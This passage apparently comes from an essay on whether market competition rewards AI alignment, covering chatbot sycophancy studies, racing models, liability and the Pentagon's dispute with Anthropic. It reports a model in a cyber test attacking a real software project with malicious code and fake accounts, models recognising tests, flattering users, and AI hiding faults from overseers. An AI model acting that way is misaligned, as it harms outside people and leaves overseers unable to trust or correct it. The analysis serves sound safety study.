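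They then ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and half as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

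People usually ask for advice to get an outside view, so the flattering model wasn't simply giving them what they wanted. Yet its users thought they had got an outside view. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group did theirs, as Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint. This is a rather ordinary form of hidden misalignment. In another of the experiments, people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a human, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

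The experiments probably overstate how strongly customers prefer flattery to good advice. They compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they had behaved unacceptably, and did not include a balanced adviser. Participants also rated only a single conversation, and did not have to pay or live with the consequences before saying whether they would come back. Some might have changed their minds if the advice had ruined a friendship. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but the experiments did not test this.

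Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their study of one conversation per person is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though OpenAI's A/B test also supports it. Users rewarded sycophancy in that test too, and the mistake became clear only through experts' doubts and several days of wider use.

### When a model recognises the test

Professional testers can examine a model more thoroughly than customers can, and customers could rely on their findings. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of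 the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model attacked a software project outside the exercise. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

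In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. So asking a model what it thinks of an action, which is about the easiest check a buyer can make, may reveal little about what it will do.

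Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This matters to buyers because models that improved through better training should also behave better at work, whereas models that only recognized the test may not. In separate research on whether models would sabotage safety work, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. It is therefore unclear how much the newer models have improved.

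Developers can search for hidden faults on a scale that customers can't match. After four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for signs that models had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first search picked out. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as those four. This is somewhat reassuring, but a buyer has to trust both the company and the Claude model that reviewed the transcripts.

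The July incident shows that expert testers can find serious misalignment and still be unable to tell how much less of it a later model has. Few customers would run Mythos 5 on a hacking task with the safeguards off, so the incident doesn't show that the model deceives its customers or that misalignment makes it sell better.

### Does concealment presuppose selfishness?

The domestication argument assumes that breeders can see the traits they select for. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that understands its own situation, including how people decide which systems to keep. They agree that such a system, if it were already a little selfish, would hide this to survive selection. But they say this makes Hendrycks's evolutionary argument circular, because he set out to explain why AI systems would become selfish, and a system that hides its selfishness must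 already be selfish.

They add that a properly Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it at any stage, and they know of no good reason to expect this. They concede that other kinds of AI deception might still end in catastrophe, but natural selection would not be the cause.

This is a strong reply to Hendrycks's claim that selection creates selfishness, but it does less to defend the market. Training can produce hidden faults without selection, and customers have the same problem wherever a fault came from. For example, GPT-4o's flattery can be explained without supposing that it flattered users in order to survive. Its training rewarded answers that people liked, and the A/B test then measured whether people liked the answers, so the test was poorly suited to catching the fault. In the Price equation,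 changes made in training are counted separately from selection. If training introduces a fault that buyers can't see, selection by buyers won't remove it, and will spread it if it helps the model sell.

Deliberate concealment doesn't require selfishness in Boudry and Friederich's sense either. They call a system selfish if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, but a system that cared only about finishing a task might also hide something from its overseers to keep them from stopping it. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich mention the idea in their introduction but set it aside as outside their paper's scope.

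Anthropic's diagnosis of the 2026 incidents fits this second route better than the first. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models. The faults are motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which is a drive to survive. But nothing in these incidents shows such faults building up from one generation of models to the next, so Boudry and Friederich's doubts about a gradual, Darwinian growth of selfishness still stand.

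## Harm to third parties and the pressure to race

Even if buyers could see every fault in an AI system, they would pay mainly for the alignment that benefits them. Some of the harm from those faults falls on people who neither buy nor sell the system. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

### The step that buyers don't pay for

In another example with invented numbers, an AI company can take three safety steps, each of which costs 10.

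| Step | Cost | Buyers pay | Company's gain | Outsiders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | −6 | 30 |

The company takes the first two steps and makes a profit of 17. All three would bring in 41 and cost 30, so the total alignment tax is negative. But the company decides one step at a time, and it skips the third, the one outsiders need most, because that step would cost 6 more than buyers will pay for it. A company that took all three would also have 6 less to spend than a rival that stopped after two.

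Buyers sometimes pay for safety that protects other people, because accidents can hurt the buyer's own business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies have a reason to pay for safety. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, which supports the optimists. But the developer may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work.

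Tsoy considers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. He assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful and that every accident costs the firm that deployed the model something. The third step in the invented example concerns harms that cost that firm very little.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

A customer may even want a developer to remove a safeguard. In early 2026, the US Defense Department insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that its contracts with the department had never included either use. By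 his account, the department threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act.

The department applied the label in March. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The courts have so far disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, a federal judge in California called a parallel designation under a different law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from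 doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, and Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

To the department, a model that refuses a lawful order is less controllable and therefore a worse product. But the limit on surveillance protects people who have no say in the contract, so giving the department more control would have meant less protection for them.

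The limit on weapons is a less clear example. Amodei's main objection was that current models aren't reliable enough and would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and the department has its own reasons to care about that. Anthropic gave up the business rather than the limits, so commercial pressure doesn't always make a company drop its limits. Few customers can blacklist a supplier, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary markets.

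### Would aligned companies ruin their owners?

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch agrees with the optimists that trillion-dollar technology companies will probably keep trying to make their systems do what they want. But he expects the companies to settle for systems reliable enough to maintain or improve their owners' competitive positions, which may fall well short of what humanity would need from all such systems together. He thinks the danger comes from companies failing to agree on a higher standard.

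Christiano asks why well-aligned systems would ruin their own shareholders, as they do in the Production Web. An aligned company would automate and trade as fast as any other, but it would use the proceeds for its owners. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Critch replies with a story about a company board and its automated chief executive. At first, the two meet regularly so that the board can correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. (Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.)

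He describes this system as highly aligned because it keeps the board "locally happy" given the competition. Christiano calls it misaligned, because he sees a system that pleases its owners from one decision to the next while drifting from what they really want as a central example of the problem alignment research is meant to solve. Another commenter asks why the automated executives wouldn't negotiate the missing agreement themselves.

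Christiano is more convincing about the end of the story, since a system that knowingly lets its owners suffocate is not trying to do what they want, but Critch better explains how it starts. Each board knowingly accepts a little less alignment in return for speed, although it would prefer that no board did. The boards are customers too, and competition makes them settle for less alignment than they want.

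Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, thinks that reasonably good one-to-one alignment, meaning alignment of each system with its own user or organisation, would remove most of the risk. Aligned AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that their course was going to kill everyone, including them. Those governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and strong enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

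Critch is less confident. He thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. Shulman accepts that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thinks they probably wouldn't.

Shulman also says that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. So even if one-to-one alignment would solve most of the problem, and customers want it, companies may hand over control before their systems are aligned.

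Another part of the exchange concerns how much a company or country would lose by continuing to spend money on people while its rivals reinvested nearly everything. Christiano supposes that the average saver reinvests 99 per cent of income and one saver only 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, the lower saver's share of it will have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is actually smaller:

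10,000^(95/99) / 10,000 ≈ 6,900 / 10,000 = 0.69

The lower saver keeps about 69 per cent of its original share, and wouldn't lose half until the economy had grown nearly 30-million-fold. The corrected figure strengthens Christiano's argument that caring about people costs little. But he assumes that both savers earn the same return. If safety precautions also cut the lower saver's return by a tenth, its share would fall to about 28 per cent of the original. A lasting performance tax could therefore reduce its share more than spending on people does. Christiano allows for this by making an exception in case one-to-one alignment turns out to be hard.

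### Models of a race

The saver in Christiano's calculation falls behind slowly, but a developer in a race can lose the whole prize through a small delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

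Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When two fully hostile teams race with μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they choose complete safety. If the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

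This model has no customers, and cutting safety always helps a team win, so Armstrong and colleagues are assuming a positive alignment tax. If customers paid enough for safety, cutting it would lower a team's score, and the race would make AI safer. The model is most relevant to precautions that slow a developer down and that buyers don't reward, like the third step.

In a model built by Robert Trager and four co-authors, cheaper alignment methods may not solve the problem, as Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align AI systems and share it with every developer. A company could then offer the same performance at lower risk, or accept the old level of risk and offer better performance. Competition favours the second choice, which can cancel the entire gain in safety. Drivers who take more risks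 because they wear seat belts show a milder form of the same behaviour.

The result has exceptions. A company that can hardly improve performance any further has little else to spend the savings on, so cheaper safety makes its systems safer. A small breakthrough may help most when companies care little about safety, because they will already have pushed performance as far as they can. Otherwise, only a large breakthrough is sure to help. Even if the market spreads good alignment techniques, as AE Studio hopes, and every company adopts them, the risk could stay the same.

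*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the added danger. In the model, they finish in 18 months. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they would take 69 months.

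Gan starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at racing speed. The common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. If the companies instead had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety but could keep racing, the chance would still be 54 per cent. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' goals. Still, they suggest why a company's spending on safety may be a poor measure of how safe the race is.

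Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an agreement wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to their opponent's last move and to who was ahead. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The game is much simpler than running an AI company, but the result suggests that a leader's restraint won't necessarily lead those behind it to show restraint too.

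### Racing and delay in 2026

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told an interviewer that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. His sister Daniela has argued that the market rewards safety. Both could be right if customers pay for only some of the company's safety work.

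Later that month, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but the new version dropped that commitment (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

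The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but the racing models partly support it. When one company slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk still falls, but much less than it would under a common rule. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, while in Gan's model all the companies are equally careful.

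Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, so the worry is probably not limited to a few dissidents. But the executives may not act as these employees fear, and the companies had not released the models.

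OpenAI also told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow more time for security. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Amodei said there that making customers wait for the necessary patching was uncomfortable. Customers wanted the model sooner, and much of the benefit of waiting went to other people whose software needed repair. So competition has not reduced safety work to what customers will pay for, at least at Anthropic.

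Some people in the industry want to keep future frontier models for the companies' own use. Customers can't reject a model they never get to try, so keeping models internal would remove whatever discipline the market provides. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Making developers pay for the harm

Optimists can reply that the law could make companies pay for harm to outsiders. In the three-step example, the company loses 6 on the third step, which would spare outsiders a harm of 30. If courts made it pay for just over a fifth of that harm, the step would be worth taking. A law requiring all three steps would also work. The company would still earn 11, down from 17, and it wouldn't fall behind its rivals because they would face the same rule. A negative total tax helps because it means companies can afford to obey a stricter law, even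 though it doesn't secure the third step by itself.

Tsoy likewise finds that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, though strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. According to GovAI, some voluntary frameworks have already served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. When competition intensifies, a legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a voluntary pledge.

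Reputation can also discourage teams from neglecting safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a model in which teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a team gets nothing if customers discover that it has neglected safety. Suppose a careless team works one and a half times as fast as a careful one, so it takes 60 per cent of the market instead of 50. If we ignore the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, carelessness is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. A large prize would justify a greater risk. The deterrent also depends on customers caring about what they discover, which is less certain when someone else suffers the harm.

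Liability works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. A victim has to show who caused the damage, and in Critch's story the courts can't find any damage while goods keep getting cheaper. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages doesn't reflect the full harm of a very large disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Rules against the worst harms therefore have to take effect before the harm occurs. The governments that would write these rules also buy AI systems and compete with one another. The Defense Department, for example, used its power to oppose a supplier's safeguards.
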